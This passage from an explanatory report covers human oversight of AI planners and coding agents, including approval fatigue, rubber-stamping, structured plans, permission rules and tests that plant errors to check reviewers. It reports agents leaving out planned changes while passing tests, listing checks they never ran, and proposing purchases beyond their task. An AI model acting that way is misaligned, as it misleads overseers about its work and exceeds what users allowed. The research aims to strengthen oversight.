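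Giving people less control at the start may increase their trust. Hastie and colleagues asked 25 people to deal with an emergency on a simulated oil rig twice, once choosing which robots to send and once agreeing to a robot assistant's proposals. The two arrangements did not differ significantly overall. But the median error rate people expected from the assistant was 10% among those who began by agreeing to proposals and 20% among those who began by choosing. The experiment did not test whether the more trusting group would notice a bad proposal.

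### When overrides improve the result

People who can override a planner will sometimes reject a good plan. Let *p* be the probability that the planner's recommendation is right, *h* the proportion of wrong plans that people catch, and *f* the proportion of right plans that they wrongly reject. If every justified override finds the better plan, the person and planner together are right with probability

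*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*.

The first term covers right plans that people accept, and the second covers wrong plans that they replace. The table uses *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1.

| | Less reliable planner | More reliable planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone is right | 62.5% | 95% |
| Right plans that people accept | 56.25% | 85.5% |
| Wrong plans that people replace | 22.5% | 3% |
| Person and planner together are right | 78.75% | 88.5% |

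The same people improve the results of one planner and worsen those of the other. With the more reliable planner, there are few errors to catch and many good plans to reject by mistake. Overrides raise the proportion of right choices only if

*p* < *h*/(*h* + *f*),

which is about 86% here.

A good display can raise the planner accuracy above which human review makes results worse, but perhaps not by much. With the fullest display in the first IMPACT experiment, people caught 81% of wrong plans and rejected 11% of right ones, which puts this limit at 88%. If they kept those rates with a planner that was right 95% of the time, the share of correct decisions would fall from 95% to 88.6%. In practice the rates would probably change, because people who seldom see a bad plan may reject fewer plans of either kind, until they approve plans without checking them.

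The formula also assumes that people always find a better plan after a justified override. If they do so only 70% of the time, the result with the less reliable planner is 72% instead of 78.75%. Showing good alternatives therefore helps even if people don't spot more errors.

### Unequal costs

Counting right choices gives every mistake the same weight. A dispatcher who wrongly replaces Plan B with Plan A lowers the score by seven points, but one who accepts a plan with a broken charging pad may lose the whole delivery.

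Take 1,000 recommendations from the planner that is right 95% of the time. Without people, 50 wrong plans go ahead. With people, only 20 do, but they also reject 95 right plans. Overrides are worthwhile if preventing 30 bad plans saves more than 95 needless changes cost. In general, if *L* is the cost of carrying out a wrong plan and *C* the cost of rejecting a right one, overrides help when

(1 − *p*)*hL* > *pfC*.

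With these figures, *L* has to be more than about 3.2 times *C*. A lost delivery could easily do that much more harm than a slightly worse route. The balance changes when a needless override is dangerous, for example if it sends the drone home when a patient needs the medicine within the hour. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking, which a designer should count as a further loss.

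People can reject fewer right plans by reviewing only the doubtful ones. Suppose the planner marks 100 of the 1,000 plans as doubtful, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Reviewers accept 63 of the 70 right plans in this group and replace 18 of the 30 wrong ones, making 81 right choices. Another 880 of the unreviewed plans are right, so the total is 961, or 96.1%, which is better than both the planner alone and a review of every plan. This works only if the planner marks wrong plans as doubtful more often than right ones, and the language-model agents that reviewed their own patches could barely tell good ones from bad.

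### The plan-then-execute experiment

A study by He and colleagues tested whether people do better when they edit a plan, check each action as the agent carries it out, or do both. The researchers randomly divided 248 online participants into four groups, which could edit the plan, check the actions, do both, or do neither. A language-model agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, starting with correct plans for three tasks and faulty plans for the other three.

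People who checked the agent's actions could approve each one, give the agent feedback, or choose an action themselves and fill in the details. They chose an action themselves 445 times and gave feedback 254 times. Of the 124 people who could check actions, 114 stepped in at least once. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one.

The table shows the percentage of correct final results.

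| Task | Starting plan | Neither | Checking only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency trades | Faulty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 2. Credit card payment | Faulty | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| 3. Television repair | Faulty | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| 4. Alarms | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| 5. Return flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
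| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing lowered the plans' average quality on a five-point scale from 3.8 for untouched plans to 3.6 in one editing group and 3.7 in the other. Editing helped in Task 1, where the agent's plan put both currency trades into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it made the second trade only if somebody split the step, and few people noticed the problem. In the three tasks that began with a correct plan, editing made the plans worse, and in Task 4 it also significantly reduced the number of correct results.

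Checking the agent's actions helped most in Task 6, where the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the user's request. People who checked could reject the itinerary, which raised the success rate, but only from about 5% to about 22%.

He and colleagues expected both kinds of involvement to improve calibrated trust, which meant trusting fully correct plans and distrusting the rest, but neither did. In every group, about half of people's judgements of the plans were calibrated. In the group with no controls, people distrusted about 14% of the faulty plans and 13% of the correct ones, so they trusted both kinds almost equally often. If people overrode plans at those rates, they would improve the results only if the planner was wrong about half the time or more. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

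Involvement also had drawbacks. People who took part in both stages reported a heavier mental load, and taking part in either stage made people less confident about that stage.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its error rates are only of historical interest. The findings about people may still apply, since newer agents also produce tidy plans that look right. But the participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and people spending their own money might check more carefully. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) also asks people to correct agents' plans that may contain errors, but it compares two planning systems, with each participant using both, so it does not repeat the test of editing against checking.

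### Errors after approval

A correct plan can still lead to a wrong result. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the agent's plan had the highest quality rating. About a third of them (235) ended in the wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but entered a wrong detail. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Someone who approves the step "select a suitable itinerary" can't check the itinerary at that point, because the agent has not yet chosen one.

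*The Default Trap* (2026) found a similar gap in more recent agents working on retail and airline tasks. Giving an agent a plan strongly affected which information it looked up first. But success rates differed from those with no plan by only −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Success also depended on the agent's later decisions, its use of tools and when it stopped.

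*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, draws on the plan-then-execute experiment to recommend that the agent plan alone and people supervise the execution. For the highest risks, it also recommends that an expert approve the plan before execution. The experiment only weakly supports the main recommendation. People who checked the actions without editing the plan got 53% of results right, compared with 54% for those who did neither, and the benefit in Task 6 may not appear in other tasks. Expert approval would also help little if the expert trusted faulty plans as readily as the participants did.

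People need to be able to return to the plan after execution begins. The experiment by He et al. did not allow this, so anyone who noticed the missing currency trade in Task 1 during execution could not add a step for it. The researchers suggest showing the agent's predicted action beside each step while people are still editing the plan. One participant wanted to test a plan and revise it after seeing the result.

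An approval can also carry limits. The dispatcher might approve Plan B on condition that the medicine arrives within 60 minutes and the chance of success stays above 95%. If a slow charger pushes the projected arrival to 65 minutes, the approval lapses. The drone is already on the pad, where it can wait safely while the dispatcher decides what to do next.

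## Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Making a drone wait on a charging pad for approval improves safety only if the dispatcher checks the plan before approving it. The dispatcher may read every line on the first day, but after 200 flights with sound plans, they may press "approve" while talking on the phone. Approving plans out of habit without properly checking them is called rubber-stamping. It leaves a record of human review without the protection that review is meant to provide.

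People start to approve plans as a formality because the plans are long, approval prompts keep coming, somebody can probably fix a mistake later, and the evidence of a mistake may be spread across many earlier steps.

### How developers stop checking

Much of the recent evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents often ask them to approve plans and actions. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about the plans that agents write before changing any code. Six of them skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or skipped past them. One read at most a page, and later found that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

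Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. That can be sensible if the inspection happens. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. If the first developer approved a team's plans and the second reviewed its code, nobody would read either closely.

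Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found similar shortcuts in interviews with 17 developers. Participants treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent when it used a language or library they did not know. They rarely watched agents work, possibly because the tasks they assigned were small. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, so habits may differ elsewhere or with today's longer tasks.

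Dhanorkar and colleagues do not consider these shortcuts lazy. Reading everything would use up much of the time the agent saves, and people may have to reread the code after each correction because the agent may have changed other parts of it. But the shortcuts work worst when a faulty result looks normal.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a fault that the available checks did not reveal. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence of it.

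People also check a system less when it succeeds. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one user described examining an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". A dispatcher could likewise stop checking after a long run of good flights. They might then miss a broken charging pad that nobody has recorded, which, unlike a low battery, does not set off a warning.

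### Fatigue and lost skill

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. Agents request so many approvals that people stop paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to step in when help is most needed.

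The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's quick "yes" rewards plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. The next version of the agent then produces more such plans, which reviewers find even easier to approve. The paper predicts this loop but does not measure it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. That difference makes the job harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn it. Their evidence that people lose skills when they use agents is also early, and some of it comes from developers' own accounts.

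Fatigue alone can make extra prompts harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper on approval gates for agents, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that sending too many actions to a tiring person can reduce safety. Suppose a planner takes 200 actions in a shift and ten of them are bad. If it sends all 200 for approval, the dispatcher may tire and catch only 30% of the bad ones, which is three. If it sends only the 40 riskiest, which include eight of the bad ones, a fresher dispatcher who catches 70% will stop five or six. These catch rates are invented. Whether sending fewer actions would stop more bad ones in practice depends on how quickly attention fades and how well the planner can identify risky actions.

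### Structured plans with visible assumptions

One response is to make each review easier to do well. WAYPOINT, the system that Felder and colleagues built after their interviews, replaces a coding agent's long chat message with a structured plan. The plan lists what the agent inspected and what it could not reach. It labels each assumption by its support, such as evidence in the code or a named outside source. For any assumption without evidence in the code, the plan must include either a test or a note of what happens if the assumption is false. Technical detail is hidden until someone opens it.

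A drone plan in this form might include the line "Assumes the charging pad works (last report six hours ago). If it does not, the drone cannot reach the clinic." The dispatcher could comment on that line or reject it. WAYPOINT counts an assumption as accepted unless the reviewer objects, because requiring a click for each one could bring back the habit of pressing "yes".

Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with WAYPOINT and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The researchers split everything the developers told the agents during review into separate requests and sorted them.

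| Subject of the request | WAYPOINT | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Layout and wording of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

Requests about tests, behaviour and construction (the top three rows) doubled from 20 to 41. Average review and revision time, including the time agents spent revising, also more than doubled, from 8.2 minutes to 18.0. Developers therefore made these requests at about the same rate per minute with either system. WAYPOINT may have worked largely by getting developers to spend longer on the plan.

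Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a WAYPOINT plan without further changes (3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4), but they did not do significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing software, so it could have missed a better understanding of the plan's assumptions. The researchers had not planted any faults in the plans, so nobody can tell whether the developers were right to be more willing to approve them, which would be a bad result if the plans were faulty.

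The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans. Every result passed the tests of required behaviour, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. One result passed although the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. To find differences that the tests missed, the researchers traced 51 of the developers' requests from the accepted plans into the finished work. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests with WAYPOINT and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode. Most of the failures in the ordinary mode were checks that the plan included but the agent never ran, so a developer who treated the plan as a record of the work would have wrongly believed those checks had been run. WAYPOINT also required agents to record evidence as they worked, which may explain its higher rate.

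### Stating the combined consequence

A clear plan does not help with an approval that comes up mid-task and covers only the next step. Suppose the medicine spoils after 60 minutes outside a fridge, and it has been out for 35 when the planner asks for 15 more minutes of charging. The request looks routine, but the flight to the clinic will take 20 minutes, which brings the total to 70. To catch this, the dispatcher would have to remember the limit and add three figures from different places.

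*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied approvals of this kind for language-model agents. In many of its cases, the proposed action was acceptable by itself but, together with earlier steps, did something the user had ruled out. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to make 12 decisions, and half of the proposals broke a restriction. The first display briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but put the combined effect into a single statement with links to the steps behind it, and left the reviewer to decide whether that effect was allowed.

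| Display | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the statement. The researchers ensured that every statement was correct and have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong one.

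People rejected more safe proposals as the displays became fuller. With the combined consequence, they caught 75.8% of unsafe proposals and wrongly rejected 14.2% of safe ones. By the override formula, wrong rejections outnumber catches when the share of unsafe proposals is below

0.142/(0.758 + 0.142) ≈ 16%.

The limit is also between 15% and 16% for the other three displays. People using the fuller displays caught more unsafe proposals, but they made about the same number of wrong rejections for each unsafe proposal they caught.

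In most real work, far fewer than 16% of proposals will be bad. If the share is 1%, people reviewing 1,000 proposals at these rates would stop seven or eight of the ten bad ones and reject about 140 good ones. At 33 seconds each, the reviews would take more than nine hours. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, reviewing would still be worthwhile if carrying out a bad proposal did more than about 18 times the harm of refusing a good one. Reviewers may not sustain these rates, because Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

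A program can take over part of this work. The one behind the combined statements records what the agent actually does and compares the result with the user's restriction. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 safe actions. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, unsafe results fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another, but each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. When its records were incomplete, the program caught only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when they were complete.

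This suggests letting the program decide the clear cases and sending people the ones where its records are incomplete. The program could reject a charging request that would spoil the medicine. If it had no record of when the medicine left the fridge, it could prompt the dispatcher for the time.

### Rules written in advance

Letting people decide whole classes of action beforehand can also reduce prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases, and compared three ways of doing so. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its task and seven, such as buying airport lounge access, went beyond it.

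One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Measure | Approve every action | Model allows some | User's own rules |
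|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Such actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unnecessary actions. Its difference from the group that approved everything was statistically reliable, but its difference from the other group was not after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves did little harm. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group.

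The data do not show why these people approved so readily. Those who objected most to a type of action could choose "never" and receive no prompts about it, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that cannot explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Some approvals may have been sensible, since everyone in the group who was asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. The day was also simulated, with no real money or messages at stake.

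"Ask" is a weaker safeguard than it appears. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two unnecessary actions and no necessary ones. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a survey would not have revealed that some were better protected than others.

Dispatchers might find narrower rules easier to commit to. A dispatcher may hesitate to choose "never" for every unplanned landing, but could forbid landings at the school during school hours and allow them at two named fields. After the dispatcher approves several landings at the same field, the planner could suggest a rule for it.

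### More effort, more confidence and better checking

Designers sometimes try to prevent skimming by making people respond to each part of a proposal. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this with two groups of 90 people recruited online. Participants decided whether a probe should follow a proposed trajectory for landing on Mars. Six charts showed quantities such as speed and heating, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Half the participants only looked at the charts, and the other half had to mark each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Everyone decided before seeing the computer's advice and could change their decision afterwards.

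Marking the charts did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether the computer was always right or right only 60% of the time. It also tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating.

Information about the situation helped more. Some participants saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere before they saw the trajectory. They were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with the computer when it was wrong. The computer's errors occurred in particular weather, so the extra screens gave a clue that the charts did not. These participants still agreed with the wrong advice in roughly 40% of cases, even though they had formed their own view first.

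Ticking boxes beside the drone's battery curve and arrival time would probably add little. A report on the charging pad's condition could expose a fault that no one would find by studying those figures, however carefully.

Faster checking is not necessarily better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's actions, people missed small errors that had a large effect. Hossain and colleagues report that a new interface tested in this work helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Someone who quickly finds one error may assume that there are no others.

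Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measures outside the display. Employers can rotate reviewers, limit the length of their shifts, occasionally have them do the underlying task without AI, and stop rewarding them for the number of approvals they process. They can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which gives reviewers some practice with bad plans and shows when their attention is slipping. A planted drone plan must never be able to reach a real drone. Recording the results is a form of staff surveillance, and reviewers may learn to hunt for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

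### When to check during a long task

When an agent carries out many steps, the designer has to decide how often a person should check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of saving time. In a study of eight people supervising agents, participants commonly checked the result, looked for the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. A late check means more work to redo, while frequent checks interrupt the person.

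A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 12 steps of one minute each, every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a check takes one minute. If the check finds a mistake, the agent repeats everything since the last check. With a check after every *k* steps, the expected time in minutes is

(12/*k*) × (*k* + 1)/0.95<sup>*k*</sup>.

This gives 25.3 minutes with a check after every step, 24.1 with one check at the end and 18.4 with a check after every four steps. If each step fails only 1% of the time, a single check at the end is fastest, at 14.7 minutes. So in terms of time alone, more reliable agents need fewer checks.

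In an experiment with 48 people, the method used by Zhou and colleagues shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. But the calculation above assumes that a person always spots a mistake and that the agent can always redo the work. Neither assumption holds when a fault shows no sign and the agent then makes a payment. A check before an irreversible step may be worthwhile to prevent harm, even if it makes the average task slower.

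### Which decisions deserve a prompt

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that current designs often make users the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person is not a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the important change happens.

As with consent and requests for help, a prompt is worth a person's attention only if a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse and the person can find out something useful. Because people tire of prompts, the question should also be one that no program can settle. The person must have time to answer, and a refusal must stop the action. Few of the drone's actions meet all these conditions.

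| Action | What the planner should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take off without enough charge to arrive | Block it | A program can check the charge |
| Change speed in a gust | Act and keep a record | The action is frequent and easy to reverse |
| Charge for ten more minutes | Act if the medicine will still arrive cold and on time | The dispatcher has already set the limits |
| Fly past the last point where it can turn back | Ask | The dispatcher can phone the clinic to check that the landing area is clear |
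| Land in a school playground | Ask | The dispatcher can find out whether children are outside |

The prompt should give the combined result and list what to check, for example, "Land in the playground? The medicine will arrive by road 20 minutes later. Please phone the school to confirm that nobody is outside." This takes longer to answer than a bare request for approval, so it is practical only if such prompts are rare.

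If dispatchers have approved the same kind of prompt 200 times in a row, either the actions were all good or people have stopped looking. The approval record doesn't show which, so someone who wasn't involved in the approvals should examine a sample of the approved actions. If all of them were sound and a mistake would do little harm, the planner can take such actions without approval. If the sample contains bad actions, the prompt has become a formality, and the designer needs to give reviewers better evidence or have a program block those actions.

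## Testing whether people understand the plan and catch its errors

Checking a sample of approved actions shows which bad plans people approved, but only after somebody has carried them out. A designer can find out earlier whether a display helps by planting bad plans in a simulator and counting how many of them people stop.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

The share of decisions that people get right doesn't by itself show whether they catch the planner's errors. Someone who accepts every plan unread scores 62.5% when three plans in eight are wrong, as in the IMPACT experiments, and 99% when one in a hundred is. Scoring correct and wrong plans separately shows that this person accepts all the correct plans (100% proper use) and rejects none of the wrong ones (0% correct rejection).

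The two rates have to be read together, since people can raise one by lowering the other. Psychologists handle this with two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the proportion of right plans that people accept and *F* the proportion of wrong plans that they accept, so that correct rejection is 1 − *F*. Then

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

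The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong plans equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting plans.

Suppose a designer compares the dispatcher's old display with two redesigns.

| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | *d*′ | *c* | Right choices if 1 plan in 100 is wrong |
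|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 60% | 1.1 | −0.3 | 79.8% |
| Redesign 1 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 89.7% |
| Redesign 2 | 90% | 43% | 1.1 | −0.7 | 89.5% |

Both redesigns raise overall accuracy by about ten points. Redesign 2 does so only by making people more willing to accept plans, so they miss more bad plans than before. Redesign 1 improves sensitivity (*d*′), but people still miss four bad plans in ten, as they did with the old display, which *d*′ alone would not show.

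### A test procedure

The steps below would test a new display for the drone's dispatchers.

1. Prepare 40 simulated flights. Have experts who did not build the planner agree on the best plan for each, using only what a dispatcher could have known at the time.
2. Make the recommendation wrong in 15 of them, for different reasons. In some, only a radio message reveals that the charging pad is broken. In others, the wind reading is an hour old, or the scoring rule ignores a deadline.
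3. In a few of the remaining 25, plant a mistake that does not change the best plan, such as a battery reading that is off by one point.
4. Divide the dispatchers at random between the old display, the new display and no planner at all.
5. For each flight, record whether the dispatcher accepts the recommendation, what they choose instead, and what they think is wrong with it.
6. Pause some flights without warning, hide the display, and ask what the planner will do next and how the flight will end.
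7. Time each decision and ask for a workload rating.
8. Test the same people again after several weeks of ordinary use.

Every planted error needs a clue that the dispatcher could find, or the test measures luck. The harmless mistakes in step 3 stop people from scoring well by rejecting any plan that contains a mistake. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports two experiments on choosing uncrewed vehicles in which a tenth of the correct recommendations contained such mistakes for this reason. Comparison with the group that has no planner shows whether people do better with the planner's help than alone.

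Asking people what is wrong with a plan shows whether they found the fault or just guessed. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, partly tested this. Their participants judged whether the program's information was accurate as well as whether its plan was right, and accepting a right plan counted as correct only if both judgements were correct. They did not have to name the faulty item, which would have been a stricter test.

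The NASA Task Load Index measures workload by asking people to rate six kinds of demand, such as time pressure and frustration, and combining the ratings into a score out of 100. It takes a few minutes, so researchers usually give it after a block of tasks. A single workload rating from 1 to 10 after every decision is cruder but shows which flights were hard. If dispatchers also report how sure they are of each decision, the designer can evaluate their confidence with the Brier score, as for a planner.

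The number of wrong plans limits how much a test can show. If the true rate of correct rejection is 70%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

decisions on wrong plans. When three plans in eight are wrong, that means 216 decisions in all. When one in a hundred is wrong, it means 8,100. The real requirement is higher, because several decisions by one person tell the designer less than the same number by different people.

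Frequent errors make a test practical, but they also keep people alert, so the first session can show only whether the display lets people catch errors. The later session, with a planted error every few days, tests whether people still catch them after a long run of good plans. It can also reveal benefits that take practice. In the second experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a fuller display gave people no advantage in the first block of 50 missions, but by the third block, people using it were more accurate and faster than people using the sparse one.

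### Measuring shared mental models

The pauses in step 6 measure understanding directly, and researchers have other ways of doing so.

| Measure | Drone example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Concept map | Does the dispatcher link "headwind" to "battery charge", as an expert would? | What is happening on this flight |
| Prediction task | Where will the drone land next? | Whether the dispatcher sees that the landing is a mistake |
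| Situation awareness probe | With the display hidden, how much charge is left, and will it last? | Facts that the dispatcher would look up instead of remembering |

To make a concept map, people rate how closely each pair of concepts is related. Five concepts make ten pairs and twenty make 190, so the list has to be short. A program such as Pathfinder then turns the ratings into a network of links, which the researcher compares with an expert's, though the expert can be wrong. A simple score is the number of links the two networks share divided by the number that appear in either. If the expert's network has six links, the dispatcher's has five and they share four, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The map does not record whether one concept increases or decreases another, so a dispatcher who thinks a headwind saves charge could end up with the same link as the expert.

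Prediction tasks come closer to the definition of a shared mental model, since teammates need to predict one another, but they have the same weakness as overall accuracy. If the drone stops to charge on 95 windy flights out of 100, a dispatcher who always answers "it will charge" scores 95%. The test should include flights on which the planner doesn't make its usual choice.

Situation awareness probes can measure perception, comprehension and projection separately if they include questions on all three. The first squad-robot study had no questions on projection. Probes were also rare in early work, and Bhaskara found that only one of five transparency experiments had measured situation awareness. Repeated probes change what people pay attention to. A dispatcher who has been asked about the battery twice will start to watch it. A short quiz, like the three questions in the WAYPOINT study,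 cannot distinguish a good understanding from a fair one.

The designer should also score each answer twice, once against the planner's projection and once against what really happens. Suppose the charging pad is broken but the planner's projection assumes it works, and the designer asks two dispatchers what the drone will do next and whether it will leave the pad fully charged. Both say it will land at the pad, but the first says it will leave fully charged and the second says it won't. Both have predicted the planner's next action, but only the second has caught its error. A score based only on agreement with the planner would favour the first dispatcher.

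### The COMPOEX experiments

Concept maps had a large trial in COMPOEX, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to build software for planning international interventions. Planners entered military, diplomatic and economic actions, and the software simulated their effects on a country's politics, economy and society. *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) describes four experiments with experienced officials and officers.

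The second experiment, in January 2007, tested whether the software's visualisations helped ten planners understand how these systems were connected. The less experienced planners answered questions as well as the more experienced ones. If that is right, good visualisations can make up for some missing experience, which matters because novices struggle to spot bad recommendations. But Kott and colleagues give no scores for this result and do not say how the same people did without the visualisations. With only ten planners, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap between the groups.

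In the fourth experiment, 25 planners used the software for two weeks, including a week of training. Their concept maps grew more like an expert's over time (*R*² = 0.89, *p* = 0.05). Together, these figures are consistent with a straight line fitted to four points. A separate group using conventional tools started at roughly the same level, but Kott and colleagues report no later score for it. Practice, or two weeks of talking to colleagues, might have produced the same improvement.

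The programme's other results concern quantity. In the first experiment, a team using conventional methods identified 10 to 44 possible unfavourable effects of a plan, depending on the scenario, while teams using the software identified up to 313 significant effects of all kinds. In the fourth, planners using the software examined over 400 actions in less than ten days, while a comparable staff without it examined 150 in more than two months. Kott and colleagues do not report planting errors in the simulations, so the results do not show whether planners would have noticed any. Participants rated the simulations as more useful for exploring possibilities than for predicting events, which suggests that they did not accept the projections uncritically.

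### Whether the planner needs a model of the person

The phrase "shared mental model" suggests that the planner should also model the dispatcher. Bhaskara describes a 2013 proposal by Joseph Lyons for two kinds of transparency. In "robot-to-human" transparency, the robot gives information about itself and its surroundings. In "robot-of-human" transparency, it shows what it has registered about the operator, including who is responsible for which task and whether the operator seems tired or distressed.

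Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that explanations usually go one way, so the person learns about the AI but the AI keeps no model of the person. They argue that agents in long projects may need a record of their collaborators, and that both people and agents need to know who has which expertise and who should review what. They think people must understand differences in knowledge well enough to coordinate, but that not everyone needs the same knowledge. Their framework draws on earlier research and three teams' experience, and nobody has tested it yet.

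People can judge a single plan without the planner having a model of them. A contrastive question works without one because the dispatcher supplies the alternative. The planner does need some facts about people when it has to choose whom to ask, when to interrupt or what to explain. For the drone, these might be who is on duty, what they may approve and which warnings they have already seen. Guesses about fatigue are riskier, because a planner that treats a silent dispatcher as exhausted might take control while they are on the phone to the clinic.

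Facts about people also go out of date. Lindley and colleagues warn that goals and plans can stay in an agent's files after their meaning has changed. For example, a dispatcher's instruction to keep away from the school may still be on file during the holidays. The display should show what the planner has recorded about its users and let them correct it. A designer can test this too by marking an absent dispatcher as available and checking that the drone waits somewhere safe when nobody answers.

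### Reliability, time pressure and trust feedback

The experiment with confidence labels is one of a series from the University of Western Australia that scores proper use and correct rejection separately. The other experiments use much the same task, and most also compare a sparse display with a fuller one that shows the program's calculations.

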